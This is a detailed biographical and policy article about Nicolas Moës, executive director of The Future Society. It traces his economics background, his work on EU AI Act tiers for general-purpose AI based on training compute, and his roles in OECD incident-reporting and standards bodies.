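# Nicolas Moës: career from economics to executive director of The Future Society

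## Education and posts, from Maastricht to The Future Society

Nicolas (Nick) Moës is a Belgian economist and, since early 2024, the executive director of The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on the governance of artificial intelligence. He was previously a research assistant at Bruegel, a Brussels think tank on European economic policy. He then spent about five years in other jobs at The Future Society, following European Union legislation on AI from Brussels.

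The Future Society began in 2014 as a student club at the Harvard Kennedy School. According to *The Future Society*, its profile on the charity job board Idealist, it is now an independent nonprofit with bases in the United States and Europe that develops and promotes rules for AI, from laws to voluntary company policies. Much of Moës's work there concerned the EU AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in 2021 and the EU adopted in 2024. The Act's provisions include duties for companies that provide general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, which can do many different tasks and be built into other firms' products.

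### Studies and first jobs

Moës earned a BSc in economics and business economics at Maastricht University in the Netherlands, then an MPhil in economics at Oxford. The fullest account of these years is *Nicolas Moës*, his staff biography from the think tank Bruegel. Neither it nor any later biography gives dates for the degrees, but he had probably finished both by January 2018, when Bruegel first published his work.

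While studying, he interned in strategy consulting at Bain & Company and at a UK policy institute that Bruegel does not name. At the institute he worked on recommendations for the international governance of global risks, the earliest sign of the subject he later made his profession. At Oxford he also helped start a student group, Economists Without Borders.

"Helped to start" is a compromise between two sources. Bruegel calls him the group's founder, while *Nicholas Moës*, an early biography from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank that spells his first name with an h, calls him a co-founder. Co-founder is the safer reading, because people often shorten it to founder and have no obvious reason to invent partners. On the consulting job, Bruegel's version is probably more reliable, because it is more specific and less flattering. ITIF says he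 worked for a "world leading strategy consulting firm", without naming the firm or mentioning that the job was an internship. Later biographies leave out the student group and the internships.

### The thesis

Bruegel described the subject of Moës's MPhil thesis as "analytical solutions for collective action problems" and its aim as joining neoclassical and institutional economics. Neoclassical economists usually model people who pursue their own interest under given rules, while institutional economists study where the rules come from and why people obey them. In later biographies, the subject is "institutional engineering for resolving the tragedy of the commons in global contexts". The two descriptions are broadly compatible, since the tragedy of the commons is a type of collective action problem. In a collective action problem, each member of a group does best for himself by acting in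 a way that leaves the whole group worse off. In the tragedy of the commons, the group does this by overusing a shared resource.

A simple example, which is not from the thesis, illustrates the problem. Four herders share a pasture. The more cows graze there, the less each one eats, so with N cows, each earns its owner 40 − N euros a month. If every herder keeps five cows, N is 20, each cow earns €20 and each herder makes €100.

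Now one herder adds a sixth cow. Every cow on the pasture then earns €19. The herder with six makes 6 × 19 = €114, a gain of €14, while the other three fall to €95 each and lose €15 between them. The group is a euro poorer, but the herder who added the cow is richer, and the others have the same reason to add cows. They stop when each keeps eight. N is then 32, a cow earns €8, and each herder makes €64, which is €36 a month less than at the start. No herder can do better alone. Keeping one cow more or one fewer would bring in €63, and going back to five while the others kept eight would bring in only €55.

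An institution can change these sums. Suppose the herders agree on five cows each and hire a warden, who fines anyone €15 a month for each cow over the limit. The sixth cow was worth €14 to its owner, so adding it now loses money, as does adding any more. Keeping to the limit is worth 4 × 36 = €144 a month to the group, so the warden is worth hiring at any wage below that. This arithmetic doesn't explain who sets up the scheme, since each herder would rather the others did it, or why anyone pays the fine. In a village, a court can enforce the fines, but there is usually no such court between states, which is presumably the difficulty that "in global contexts" refers to.

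Moës applied the same reasoning to AI in February 2020, as a guest on *On the Long-term Importance of Current AI Policy*, a podcast episode from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks. The host, Lucas Perry, asked whether it might be rational for countries to race each other to more capable AI. Moës replied that an "institutional entrepreneur" could break the race by building an institution that both sides accept as legitimate and that enforces their promise to cooperate. The shared resource in his version is the time left before superintelligence, AI well beyond human ability, and racing uses it up too fast. He conceded that such an institution is costly to build, but thought the cost too small to justify going without one. He cited the nuclear arms treaties as a precedent, though he called them far from perfect, and counted The Future Society among the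 organisations already doing this kind of work.

The claim about cost is the weak step in the argument. In the pasture example, all four herders can work out that €144 a month is at stake. Nobody knows the corresponding figure for an AI race, and the players may not even agree that there is a loss to avoid. Jared Brown, the other guest and the institute's adviser on government affairs, came close to this objection when he said that the case for racing depends on how much risk each side sees in the technology. This gave him hope, because better information about a shared danger could change what each side wants to do. That is a fair reply, but it means the institution can work only if the sides are persuaded of the danger, and Moës's answer had mostly been about enforcement.

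### From Bruegel to The Future Society

At Bruegel, Moës worked on innovation and competition policy. He published his first piece there on 10 January 2018 and six more by 23 August, on subjects ranging from the EU budget to health care. The think tank's older website keeps a copy of his profile, *Nicolas Moës*, under the heading "Former scholars", but the text still describes his work there in the present tense. His biographies tend to be out of date in this way, which matters when dating his later jobs.

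The date of his move is uncertain by some months. He was at The Future Society by 28 January 2019, when he spoke at a Brussels conference on AI and diplomacy. The programme, ITIF's *The Impact of AI on Diplomacy and International Relations* (2019), lists him as "AI Policy Researcher". *Event Recap* (2019), by Höne and Chivot, two of the conference's organisers, does the same. Bruegel published one more of his works, a co-written book on welfare states, in July 2019, after he had left, so publication dates are a poor guide to when he changed employers. On the podcast, Moës spoke of a US–China technology summit in June 2018 as something "we organized", which could suggest an earlier move, but he may have meant only that The Future Society organised it. Bruegel was still publishing his work that month.

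At the conference he argued that cooperation between governments was failing and that the weak global governance of AI was one result. He wanted companies, civil society and universities to share the task with states, and he worried that AI would leave some countries behind.

Moës joined The Future Society as a researcher, and his titles changed several times over the next five years. By mid-2019 he was a "policy researcher and project manager", according to the author note in *Digitalisation and European welfare states* (Petropoulos, Marcus and colleagues, 2019), the book he had worked on at Bruegel. His job was to study the effects of AI on the economy and society and to track legislation.

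By February 2020 the Future of Life Institute was introducing him as The Future Society's "Brussels-based representative". He had probably represented the organisation there from early on, rather than being promoted to the role. ITIF's early biography already describes him as a researcher and The Future Society's representative in Brussels, and the only event the biography lists is the January 2019 conference.

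On the podcast, he said that policymakers who had heard he knew about AI would ask him for a position paper or invite him to a workshop or an expert group. He expected the first binding European law on AI to shape every later one, because legislators seldom reopen a settled text. He therefore argued that people worried about artificial general intelligence, AI with human-level ability across most tasks, should join the debates of the day about fairness and safety, or they would lack the standing to advise later. He said that raising the long-term worry directly was "politically not feasible" in Brussels, so he thought it better to get requirements on safety and robustness into the early texts and hope that later drafters would copy them. He set out this plan more than a year before the Commission proposed the AI Act, so it is evidence only of his intentions.

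The next title is the hardest to place in time. *Nicolas Moës*, a profile on the AI policy website of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), gives his title as "Head of Operations and EU AI Policy" in the heading and Director for European AI Governance in the text. Most likely someone updated the text but not the heading, which would make head of operations the older title and place it somewhere between early 2020 and late 2023. Both titles are now out of date.

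Moës was director for European AI governance at the start of November 2023, when The Innovator featured him in its *Interview Of The Week* during the same week as Britain's AI Safety Summit. The AI Act was then in the final stretch of negotiation, with a decisive meeting due on 6 December. His work covered the obligations the Act would impose and how to enforce them. On enforcement, he was studying how to design an EU AI Office and what powers to give it. He criticised companies that welcomed oversight in public but then wanted to assess their own safety, which he compared to "asking students to grade their own homework".

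He also argued to European businesses that if the Act placed no duties on the handful of firms that develop the large models, liability would fall by default on the companies that use them, which have no control over the training data or the safeguards. By then he was plainly arguing for a particular outcome, though biographies from the same period still described him as someone who "studies and monitors" legislation.

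### The succession of 2024

Nicolas Miailhe was chief executive of The Future Society until December 2023. After a search, the board chose Moës early in 2024 to succeed him, with the title of executive director, and the organisation announced the choice on 27 March. Moës had by then worked there for at least five years.

One version of his biography credits him with five years of senior management. The five years before his appointment as executive director began in early 2019, when he was an AI policy researcher and then a policy researcher and project manager. A project manager in a small organisation may well have more responsibility than the title suggests, but the dated evidence supports only five years of employment. His first title that clearly belongs to senior management is head of operations, which is undated.

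Biographies written since the appointment describe his work on legislation in the past tense and list his current responsibilities as management, strategy and relations with the people and institutions the organisation deals with. IAPP's *Nick Moës*, a speaker profile from a professional association for privacy and AI governance, adds a second role in 2025, secretary of the board. SCAI's *Nicolas MOES* (2025), from a Singapore conference on AI that April, has "Director, The Future Society, France" at the top and "Executive Director" in the text, which looks like shorthand rather than another change of job.

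These later profiles are much less independent of one another than their number suggests. Bruegel's old biography ends with the words "persists in learning Dutch and Mandarin", as do profiles from the OECD, the IAPP and others. Evidently his employers and conferences have reused one text, with updated titles and small revisions. In 2020 it described him as an economist focused on the impact of AI on "geopolitics, the economy and society"; by late 2023 the subject was general-purpose AI, and "industry" had replaced "society". When five institutions agree about his thesis or his years at Bruegel, that is therefore only one account, which he or his employer probably wrote. The conference programme of January 2019 and the author note from the middle of that year are better evidence, at least for his titles, because each shows which job he held at a particular date.

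The same caution applies to whether he still holds the post. The World Economic Forum's *Nicolas Moës* lists him as executive director above a 2026 copyright line, but websites often renew such lines automatically. *Nick Moës*, from the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that supports work on emerging technologies, is better evidence because it has been updated in other respects and still listed him as executive director of The Future Society in August 2026.

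## Publications, from welfare states to general-purpose AI

### Bruegel, 2018–2019

At Bruegel, Moës wrote mostly about trade and public money. Bruegel credits him with six blog posts, a policy paper and a book. The first post, with Robert Kalcik and Guntram Wolff, came out while EU politicians were deciding what to do with Britain's seats in the European Parliament after Brexit. The three wanted to bring the parliament closer to equal representation, as far as the EU treaties allow. In another post, Moës and Sonali Chowdhry estimated how exposed countries outside the EU were to its new data protection law. They looked at how digital each country's service exports to the EU were, and how large those exports were relative to its GDP.

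Moës and Zsolt Darvas wrote a post about the EU's next seven-year budget. The European Commission had proposed spending 6% more on cohesion policy, which supports poorer regions, and 4% less on agriculture. They calculated that, after inflation, cohesion spending would fall by 7% and agricultural spending by 15%.

Three of the posts, on world trade, the EU budget and China's first current account deficit in 17 years, have no named co-author. These are the surest examples of his own writing, though in them he mostly surveys existing data and other economists' views. His four joint publications from 2018 list their authors alphabetically, so the order doesn't show who did what.

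The policy paper, *The macroeconomic implications of healthcare*, is the most technical of the four. Moës wrote it with Darvas, Yana Myachenkova and David Pichler, and they used a standard method, data envelopment analysis, to compare the efficiency of national health systems. The method takes the best performers in a sample as the benchmark and estimates how much less each of the others could have spent for the same result.

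In an invented example, country A spends €2,000 per person a year on health care and has a life expectancy of 78 years, while country B spends €4,000 and reaches 82. An equal mix of the two would spend €3,000 and reach 80. If country C spends €4,000 and also reaches 80, its score is 3,000 ÷ 4,000, or 75%. Judging by A and B, it could have reached 80 for a quarter less money.

The method is attractive because it needs no theory of how hospitals produce health. But people in country C may be less healthy because they smoke more, and a calculation this simple would count that as inefficiency in the health system. A score of 100% means only that no country or mix of countries in the sample does better, so a country with that score may still be wasteful. Darvas, Moës and their co-authors found significant differences between countries and concluded that governments should respond. A low score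 is a good reason for a government to look for waste, but it doesn't show what to change.

### Automation and the welfare state

The book on welfare states, published in July 2019, is the only one of the eight works with a chapter on AI. Petropoulos and colleagues asked how governments will pay for the welfare state if technology holds down what people earn from work. They also asked how governments can protect workers who find jobs through online platforms and are neither employees nor self-employed in the traditional sense.

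The authors were fairly optimistic about jobs. They expected digitalisation to move workers from existing jobs and tasks to new ones, possibly increasing overall employment. They based this partly on the history of cars, which destroyed most of the work that depended on horses but created jobs in car factories and later in the motels and fast-food restaurants that served drivers. They also cited a survey in which 74% of Europeans expected robots and AI to destroy more jobs than they created, while only 44% thought a machine could do their own job.

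The next technology may not resemble the last one, which weakens any such argument. The authors acknowledged this and wrote that the effects of machine learning on employment were not yet clear.

More worryingly, they found that labour's share of national income appeared to be falling. European welfare states depend largely on taxes and levies on employment, so they can lose funding even if nobody loses a job. If workers receive 60% of national income and the government takes 30% of that for the welfare state, it collects 18% of national income. If labour's share falls to 55%, the same levy brings in 16.5%. To get back to 18%, the government must raise the levy to almost 33%, which makes workers more expensive to employ, or tax something else.

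The recommendations accordingly cover adequate social protection for all workers, including platform workers, and new thinking about how to fund it. They also cover education, training and the possibility of high unemployment, apparently as a precaution rather than a forecast. Measures for the EU are separate from those for national governments.

The book predates ChatGPT by more than three years, and its picture of AI is now dated. Its example of a coming upheaval was the self-driving car, and it described machines that could outperform people in "a series of cognitive tasks". Its conclusion about jobs is therefore based on the automation of the 2010s and earlier, and doesn't establish what happens when AI does a large part of office work.

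Here the names aren't in alphabetical order, so their order may be meaningful. The two Bruegel fellows, Georgios Petropoulos and J. Scott Marcus, come first, followed by Moës and then Enrico Bergamini, a research assistant. This suggests that Moës had a supporting role. The book doesn't attribute chapters to individual authors, so it is impossible to say which findings are his, although his author note lists automation, labour markets and social security among his research subjects.

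### Defining general-purpose AI

By 2022 Moës was working on how to define general-purpose AI. The draft AI Act sorted AI systems by intended purpose, but some systems had no particular purpose. The EU's member states proposed a definition of general-purpose AI so broad that it might have covered linear regression, which fits a straight line to data. In a survey of European start-ups, 45% said their systems were general-purpose under this definition, and another 13% weren't sure.

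In *Operationalising the Definition of General Purpose AI Systems*, Uuk, Gutierrez and Tamkin (2023) compared proposed definitions, including two that they credited to Moës. These two definitions may come from *Fantastic Beasts and How to Tame Them*, an earlier memo on the subject. Under the definition he preferred, a system is general-purpose if it scores above a percentage that he left unspecified on a standard EU test of generality, run by a "European Benchmarking Institute". His temporary definition, which did not require such a test, covered any system that could foreseeably carry out a broad range of tasks (for example, ten or more) from an official EU list without substantial modification.

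Both definitions leave the hard part to an institution, which fits with Moës's thesis on institutional engineering. The official list did not exist, and the result depends heavily on who writes it. Uuk and colleagues compared two American lists of what people do at work, one with 19,500 tasks and the other with 300 broader activities. The longer list treats "recommending" economic policies and "advising" on them as separate tasks, so a single skill counts twice. A fairly narrow system could therefore reach ten on the longer list and still fall well short on the shorter one.

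Counting also ignores quality. Uuk and colleagues pointed out that a crude autocomplete program can in theory write the rest of a complex report, though badly. A developer who knows the limit is ten also has a reason to declare nine. The test Moës preferred would deal with the first problem because it measures performance.

### The 2023 blueprint

His main signed work on AI policy is The Future Society's *Heavy is the Head that Wears the Crown*, a proposal for sorting general-purpose AI into tiers. It came out on 27 September 2023, in the last months of negotiation over the AI Act. The Future Society lists Moës and Frank Ryan, again in alphabetical order, as the team behind it, and other writers cite the two as its authors.

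Moës and Ryan identified seven challenges that arise mostly with general-purpose and generative AI, including generalisation, concentration of power and misuse. Generalisation presumably refers to a model's ability to do things nobody specifically trained it to do, which makes its risks hard to list in advance. They also complained that most definitions confuse models with the products built on them, and thought it disproportionate to give the makers of both the same duties.

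They proposed three tiers. The lowest was generative AI systems, the products, which had more than 400 providers at the time. The middle tier was Type-I models, with about 14 providers, and the top tier was Type-II models, the cutting edge, with about ten. Six companies offered both types of model, so the rules for models would have applied to about 18 companies. Type-II providers would have had to meet every requirement in the blueprint, Type-I providers only some, and providers of generative AI systems fewer still.

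The types differ in how general a model's capabilities are, which Moës and Ryan considered a good predictor of its risk. Since generality is hard to measure, they suggested using training compute instead, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Developers know this figure and can predict it before training because it accounts for much of the cost. Regulators would update the threshold over time until someone found a better measure.

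To see how a regulator would place a model, suppose that a developer trains one for 90 days, about 7.8 million seconds, on 10,000 chips. Each chip can perform 3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, but chips seldom run at full capacity. Guillem Bas, in *Operationalising the definition of highly capable AI*, a research note for a group that studies global catastrophic risks, gives 30–40% as the usual range. At 35%, the training takes

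10,000 × (3 × 10¹⁴) × 0.35 × 7.8 million ≈ 8.2 × 10²⁴ operations.

The Future Society's summary of the blueprint gives no figure for the boundary between the two types, so this example uses 10²⁴ training operations, which Bas suggested for a similar category. The model is then Type II, and its developer has the full set of duties. A firm that uses it to build an assistant for drafting contracts is offering a generative AI system and has the fewest duties. A smaller general-purpose model sold by the same developer and trained with 10²³ operations would be Type I.

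According to Bas, about ten models from seven organisations were above 10²⁴. If compute had been the only criterion, a top tier of about ten providers would have needed a threshold around or slightly below that level.

### Google's objections

Google argued against this kind of rule in October 2023, in *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI*. It was responding to the tiers then under negotiation, not to Moës and Ryan, but it rejected compute, the measure they had chosen. Google argued that more compute produces a more capable model only if the design, training method and data stay the same, and in practice all three keep changing. Small models such as Mistral 7B already performed surprisingly well for their size. A threshold could therefore miss a dangerous model that took little compute to train.

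Algorithmic progress is a serious objection to any fixed threshold. Bas, who favoured compute, cited estimates that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given level of language ability every 5 to 13 months. At that rate, a capability that once took 10²⁵ operations would take between about 4 × 10²³ and 3 × 10²⁴ after two years. Moës and Ryan planned for updates, but a regulator would have to make them often and would need good evidence each time.

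Google also argued, less convincingly, that two models trained with the same compute would not be equally safe if only one had been through careful data checks and safety tests. That is true, but the threshold determines which developers must do those checks and tests. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) defends compute only as a first filter for models that deserve a closer look. Regulators can measure it early and outsiders can verify it, though it is an imperfect guide to risk.

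The two sides disagreed less than it seems about what to measure in the long run. Google wanted regulators to judge models by performance tests, which it compared to crash tests for cars. Moës had preferred a test of generality in 2022, and Bas reports that he and Ryan proposed benchmarks of how well a model generalises across tasks. One candidate was the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a set of puzzles designed to test reasoning rather than memory. Bas advised against using such benchmarks yet because the methods weren't robust enough, and Google conceded that performance tests in general were not well established.

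Moës and Ryan disagreed with Google mainly about what to do until good tests existed. They would have imposed binding duties straight away, based on a rough measure. Google would have limited the law to general-purpose AI in high-risk uses and left the most advanced models to a code of practice, with voluntary codes determining how to test them. Google's position was reasonable if good tests were coming soon, or if little could go wrong before then, but it offered no evidence for either.

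*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still listed evaluation among the unsolved problems. Moës appears to be one of its roughly thirty authors, but in a list that long, his name shows little more than that he contributed something and accepted the result.

### The tiers in the adopted Act

On 8 December 2023, EU negotiators reached a political agreement that sorted general-purpose AI by risk, according to *The EU AI Act* (2023), a primer from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The Future Society's *TFS supports the approval of the EU AI Act* (2024) describes two levels of duty. Every provider of a general-purpose model must produce technical documentation and publish a summary of its training data. If a model presents a "systemic risk", its provider must also test and evaluate it rigorously and protect it against cyberattack.

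The law presumes that a model belongs in the upper level if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission can also put a model there by its own decision or after a warning from a panel of scientists, as the Austrian regulator RTR explains. An annex to the Act, in the Official Journal of the European Union (2024), lists further criteria, including benchmark results and a version of Moës's task count, the number of tasks a model can do.

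The Act clearly differs from the blueprint in two ways. It has no separate tier for generative AI products, so the duties that apply to them depend mostly on how people use them, and its threshold for models is probably much higher. The presumption does not cover the model in the example above, at 8.2 × 10²⁴ operations, but would after another three weeks of training. Of the nine models that Bas lists above 10²⁴, only GPT-4 was also above 10²⁵, so the law's upper tier was at first much narrower than the one Moës and Ryan had in mind. ICFG, a think tank, has since called for a third tier above it, with its own compute threshold, for the next generations of models.

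A more basic objection is that these tiers don't belong in the Act at all. The rest of the law takes a risk-based approach, in which duties depend on what an AI system is for, and it defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. One can at least try to estimate both for a program that screens job applicants. A model with thousands of possible uses has no single probability to estimate, so the law uses the size of the training run instead. Google made a version of this argument before the agreement, saying that a model's size or popularity does not predict its level of risk.

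The best answer is that some dangers come from the model itself and not from any one use. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, point out that a model acquires its capabilities in training and passes them on to every product built on it. If a model can help someone make a weapon, and the law covers only individual uses, regulators have to deal with the problem again in each product. This is a good reason to have separate rules for models, but it doesn't show that compute is the right way to choose which models face the stricter rules, and the critics still have a point about that.

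Schwab and colleagues examined twenty jurisdictions, excluding the United States and China, and found that only the EU legally requires developers to evaluate their models.

### The question of influence

According to Bas, the idea of tiers hardly existed at the start of the legislative process, and Moës and Ryan were among those who took it up. Within about a month of the publication of their blueprint, the presidency of the Council, which represents the member states, had proposed a category of "very capable foundation models" and won broad support for it. The timing alone does not show that the blueprint led to the tiers in the Act.

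But Moës and Ryan were not the only ones to propose tiers. Bas also cites an article by Kai Zenner from July 2023, two months before the blueprint. Bruegel's *Adapting the European Union AI Act to deal with generative artificial intelligence* suggested much lighter duties for models that were not "systemically important". The idea came from the Digital Services Act, an EU law that already placed extra duties on the largest online platforms. RCG, the group for which Bas wrote his note, also wanted a compute threshold. The negotiators could have taken the idea of tiers from any of these sources, or directly from the Digital Services Act.

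Moës's Foresight Institute profile describes him as "active on the EU AI Act drafting". This is plausible, but the phrase comes from his much-reused biography and doesn't connect him with any particular clause. Better evidence would be a draft of the Act with wording taken from the blueprint, or a negotiator's statement that the blueprint was a source.

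## Expert groups and standards committees

While he was writing about the AI Act, Moës sat on several bodies that settle the details of AI policy, such as what counts as an AI incident or how a company should test its software. His seats at the OECD are the best documented.

### The OECD's expert groups

Moës's OECD profile lists him in two expert groups, one on AI incidents and one on risk and accountability. The Foresight Institute also lists him in a third, on agentic AI. He probably joined that one later, since the biography SCAI posted in April 2025 doesn't mention it.

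Under the OECD's (2024) terms of reference for these groups, experts are nominated by governments and by four bodies that represent business, trade unions, civil society and the internet's technical community. The group's co-chairs then decide whom to invite, and they or the OECD's staff can also approach people directly. Someone from a nonprofit could have been nominated or approached directly, and it isn't clear which applied to Moës. Members serve one-year terms, and renewal depends partly on attendance. The work is unpaid and takes at least two and a half hours a month, mostly on video calls. Membership is usually tied to a person's job, so members who change employer have to tell the OECD, which may replace them.

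The groups only advise. They are not official OECD bodies and cannot issue guidance in the OECD's name. They aim for consensus, but under their terms, a bare majority is enough for "rough" consensus, so a member may have opposed a text that his group supported.

The risk and accountability group compares the main frameworks for managing AI risk and looks for ways to make them compatible. According to the OECD's *AI Risk & Accountability*, it has also worked on guidance on how companies that make or use AI can find, prevent and remedy the harm their systems cause.

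The agentic AI group began by defining its terms. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* defines an AI agent as a system that acts on its surroundings with some autonomy to reach a goal. Agentic AI usually means several agents that split up a complex task and work on it for long periods with little supervision. A program that books a flight would be an agent, and a team of programs that organises a whole conference would be agentic AI. Luis Aranda and Kasumi Sugimoto of the OECD prepared the underlying report, which came out on 13 February 2026. According to PPC Land's *OECD maps what agentic AI actually is*, more than 190 experts attended a workshop on it, so membership in the group is almost no evidence of what any one person contributed.

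### The common reporting framework for AI incidents

More is known about the incidents group, which the OECD formally set up in January 2023. Its members helped define an AI incident and design a standard report for one. They also advised on the AI Incidents Monitor, an OECD database that draws on news stories.

*Defining AI incidents and related terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to actual harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly have led to such harm, such as a self-driving car narrowly missing a cyclist, is a hazard. An incident can happen before anyone uses the system, for example if a developer breaks copyright law by training a model on protected work.

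The standard report followed on 28 February 2025, in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) began with 88 possible fields from four existing sources, including an OECD portal for product recalls and an independent database of AI incidents, and kept 29. Ten of these appeared in at least three of the sources, and the other 19 filled gaps.

Only seven fields are mandatory. The table gives an invented example of how a job applicant might fill them in after hiring software rejected her.

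| Mandatory field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Title | Hiring software rejects parents |
| Description | The software marks down anyone with a gap in employment, including parental leave |
| Link between the AI system and the incident | Direct cause |
| Who is reporting | An affected person |
| Supporting material | Rejection email |
| Severity | Incident |
| Type of harm | Human or fundamental rights |

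She chooses the link, the severity and the type of harm from menus. The severity menu runs from hazard through serious hazard, incident and serious incident to disaster.

The menus matter once there is more than one report. Suppose authorities in Belgium, Canada and Japan each receive a complaint about the same software. If each uses its own form, the Belgians may file it under discrimination, the Canadians under software faults and the Japanese under consumer complaints, and nobody will connect the three. With shared fields, all three record the same type of harm and the same business function, human resources, so a search of the combined records finds all three. If the reports also name the same product, the fault is probably in the software and not in how one employer used it.

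But the product's name is optional, as are the business function, the developer, the date and the country. A report with only the seven mandatory entries can describe one event, but it may not be enough to show that two reports concern the same system, or to count incidents by country. The leniency makes sense because anyone may file a report, and a rejected applicant often can't know which software rejected her. Developers reporting on their own products don't have this problem. Perset and colleagues let authorities make more fields mandatory, and authorities should probably do so for developers.

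Severity is also a problem because Perset and Aranda let each country decide what makes an incident serious, so two authorities can choose the same term from the list and mean different things by it.

The case for agreeing on a format early is that reconciling national systems after countries have built them would be expensive. Better data would also help. The OECD's *AI Incidents* describes an exponential increase in recorded incidents but says that the press and academic papers probably cover only a small part of the total. An increase in news stories could mean that AI is causing more harm, or just that journalists are writing more about it. Reports from the people involved would help distinguish the two, and the OECD plans to let them submit reports directly to the monitor.

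Both papers acknowledge Moës by name. He is one of 43 people whom Perset and Aranda credit with oral or written contributions in 2024, and one of 44 in the 2025 paper. These credits are better evidence than his biographies that he took part in the work and didn't just hold a seat, because they come from the people who did the drafting. OECD staff wrote both papers, government delegates commented on them, and neither paper connects Moës with a particular definition or field.

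The seat clearly gave him access, every month or so, to people who were useful to someone trying to influence the AI Act. The same lists include officials from the European Commission, which had proposed the Act, and from the American standards institute NIST. The 2024 paper also modelled its definition of a serious incident on the one then under discussion for the Act.

### The two meanings of GPAI

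The 2025 paper came out under the name of the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental initiative often called GPAI. Moës's biographies use the same abbreviation for general-purpose AI, the subject of his work. A reader who sees "GPAI" a few lines above a list of OECD expert groups could easily conclude that he sits on the partnership too.

Nicolas Miailhe, Moës's predecessor at The Future Society, held that seat. The OECD's *Nicolas Miailhe* calls him an appointed expert to the partnership, and an OECD events page says he represented civil society on its steering committee. The two men share a first name and both belong to the OECD groups on incidents and on risk, which probably makes them easier to confuse.

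The partnership's own lists also suggest that Moës had no seat. Its *Responsible AI Working Group Report* (2021) lists Miailhe as one of 11 observers alongside 35 experts, and as co-lead of a project on AI and the environment, but doesn't list Moës. Moës is also absent from a later list for the same group, which names Miailhe as a co-lead, and from the OECD's *Working Group on Data Governance*. The partnership also had groups on the future of work and on innovation, so these lists don't quite rule out a seat, but none of Moës's biographies mentions one.

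The distinction has become less clear since July 2024, when the partnership merged with the OECD's work on AI and kept the GPAI name, according to the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*. The OECD then began combining the two sets of experts into one community, which now has more than 500 members. The Future Society's *The Athens Roundtable on AI and The Rule of Law* (2026) accordingly refers to a "GPAI OECD.AI Expert workshop" on incidents. Moës's OECD seats may therefore make him part of the partnership's wider expert community today, though this is still different from the appointment Miailhe held before the merger.

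Moës once worked for the partnership as a contractor's employee. In 2020 its responsible AI group commissioned a survey of the field from The Future Society, which had two months to complete it. The resulting report, *Areas for Future Action in Responsible AI*, names him as one of three analysts on the project team. The team catalogued 214 initiatives and assessed 30 of them in detail. It used an "Institutional Engineering approach" to decide what counted as an initiative. Moës's biographies use the same term for his thesis, so he may well have contributed to the method. One of the 30 initiatives was SC 42, an international standards committee on which he later described himself as a Belgian representative.

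### The standards committees

SC 42 drafts AI standards for the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its electrical counterpart, the IEC. JTC 21 does similar work for the European bodies CEN and CENELEC, and can adopt SC 42's texts or write its own. Experts join both committees through their national standards bodies, which also cast the votes. Moës was a member of both "as a Belgian representative", which means that he took part through the Belgian delegation. This doesn't imply that he spoke for the Belgian government, since delegates often work for companies, universities or nonprofits.

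JTC 21 matters more for the AI Act, which leaves much of the technical detail to standards. The Act requires high-risk systems, including most hiring software, to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, but it doesn't say what level that is or how to measure it. The European Commission can ask CEN and CENELEC for a standard that does. JTC 21 drafts the text and the national bodies vote on it. If the Commission is satisfied, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities must then presume that a system meeting the standard also meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

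Without a standard, the maker of the hiring software has to decide for itself which errors to measure and how many are acceptable, and then defend those choices to the authorities. If a standard requires it to compare error rates for different groups of applicants and keep the results, the company runs the tests and files the records. An authority that still thinks the software is too inaccurate then has to show why. The company can also ignore the standard and prove compliance in some other way, but few companies would choose the extra work.

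The presumption applies only to the requirements the standard covers. If the standard covers only accuracy, the company must show separately that a person can oversee the software properly, which the Act also requires. Even a widely used ISO standard gives no such protection unless the European bodies adopt it and the Commission publishes the reference.

A committee that decides how to measure accuracy decides part of what the law means in practice. Critics object that big companies can afford to send staff to years of technical meetings, while most consumer groups and nonprofits can't. Moës's participation slightly offset this imbalance. The extent of his influence is unknown because nothing links him to a particular standard.

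The dates of his membership are also vague. He can't have joined JTC 21 before 2021, when CEN and CENELEC created it. The Foresight Institute gives 2024 as the end of his membership of both committees, but SCAI described him as a member in April 2025, and the World Economic Forum's profile still does. The end date is more credible, because somebody must have updated the text to add it, whereas the present tense may be left over from an earlier version. He became executive director in 2024 and may not have had time for the committees after that. If he did leave that year, he left before JTC 21 had finished the main standards for the Act.

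### Other panels and an award

The Foresight Institute's profile of Moës lists several more roles and is the only evidence for them. Most are missing from the April 2025 biography. He may have taken these on later, or the biography, which is shorter, may have left them out.

Two of Moës's roles are with organisations that bring companies and civil society together. He is a member of the World Economic Forum's AI Governance Alliance, which the forum started in 2023, though the forum's profile of him doesn't list this membership. He also sits on the EU steering committee of the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that large technology companies founded in 2016. It is unrelated to the Global Partnership on AI.

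Moës is an expert for two research projects. One is the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, in which researchers repeatedly ask the same people for predictions about AI to see how their opinions change and, eventually, who was right. His place on the panel is not evidence that his forecasts are accurate. The other project is the AI Risk Index at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

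SCAI lists Moës as a participant in the Singapore conference on AI safety research on 26 April 2025. The following month, the organisers published the *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which divides the field into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and monitoring and controlling systems once they are in use. It also argues that rival companies and countries can share some safety research without giving up a competitive advantage. That argument would probably appeal to Moës, whose thesis was about getting rivals to cooperate. His Foresight biography lists an "international AI safety & trust research agenda" among his publications. This is presumably the *Singapore Consensus*, but it drew on about a hundred participants, and his attendance doesn't show that he wrote any of it.

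CIDOB, a Barcelona think tank on international affairs, named him one of its "35 under 35" future leaders. The Foresight biography attributes the choice to his "thought leadership" on global governance and the regulation of powerful AI, but does not give the year.

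## The Future Society under his direction since 2024

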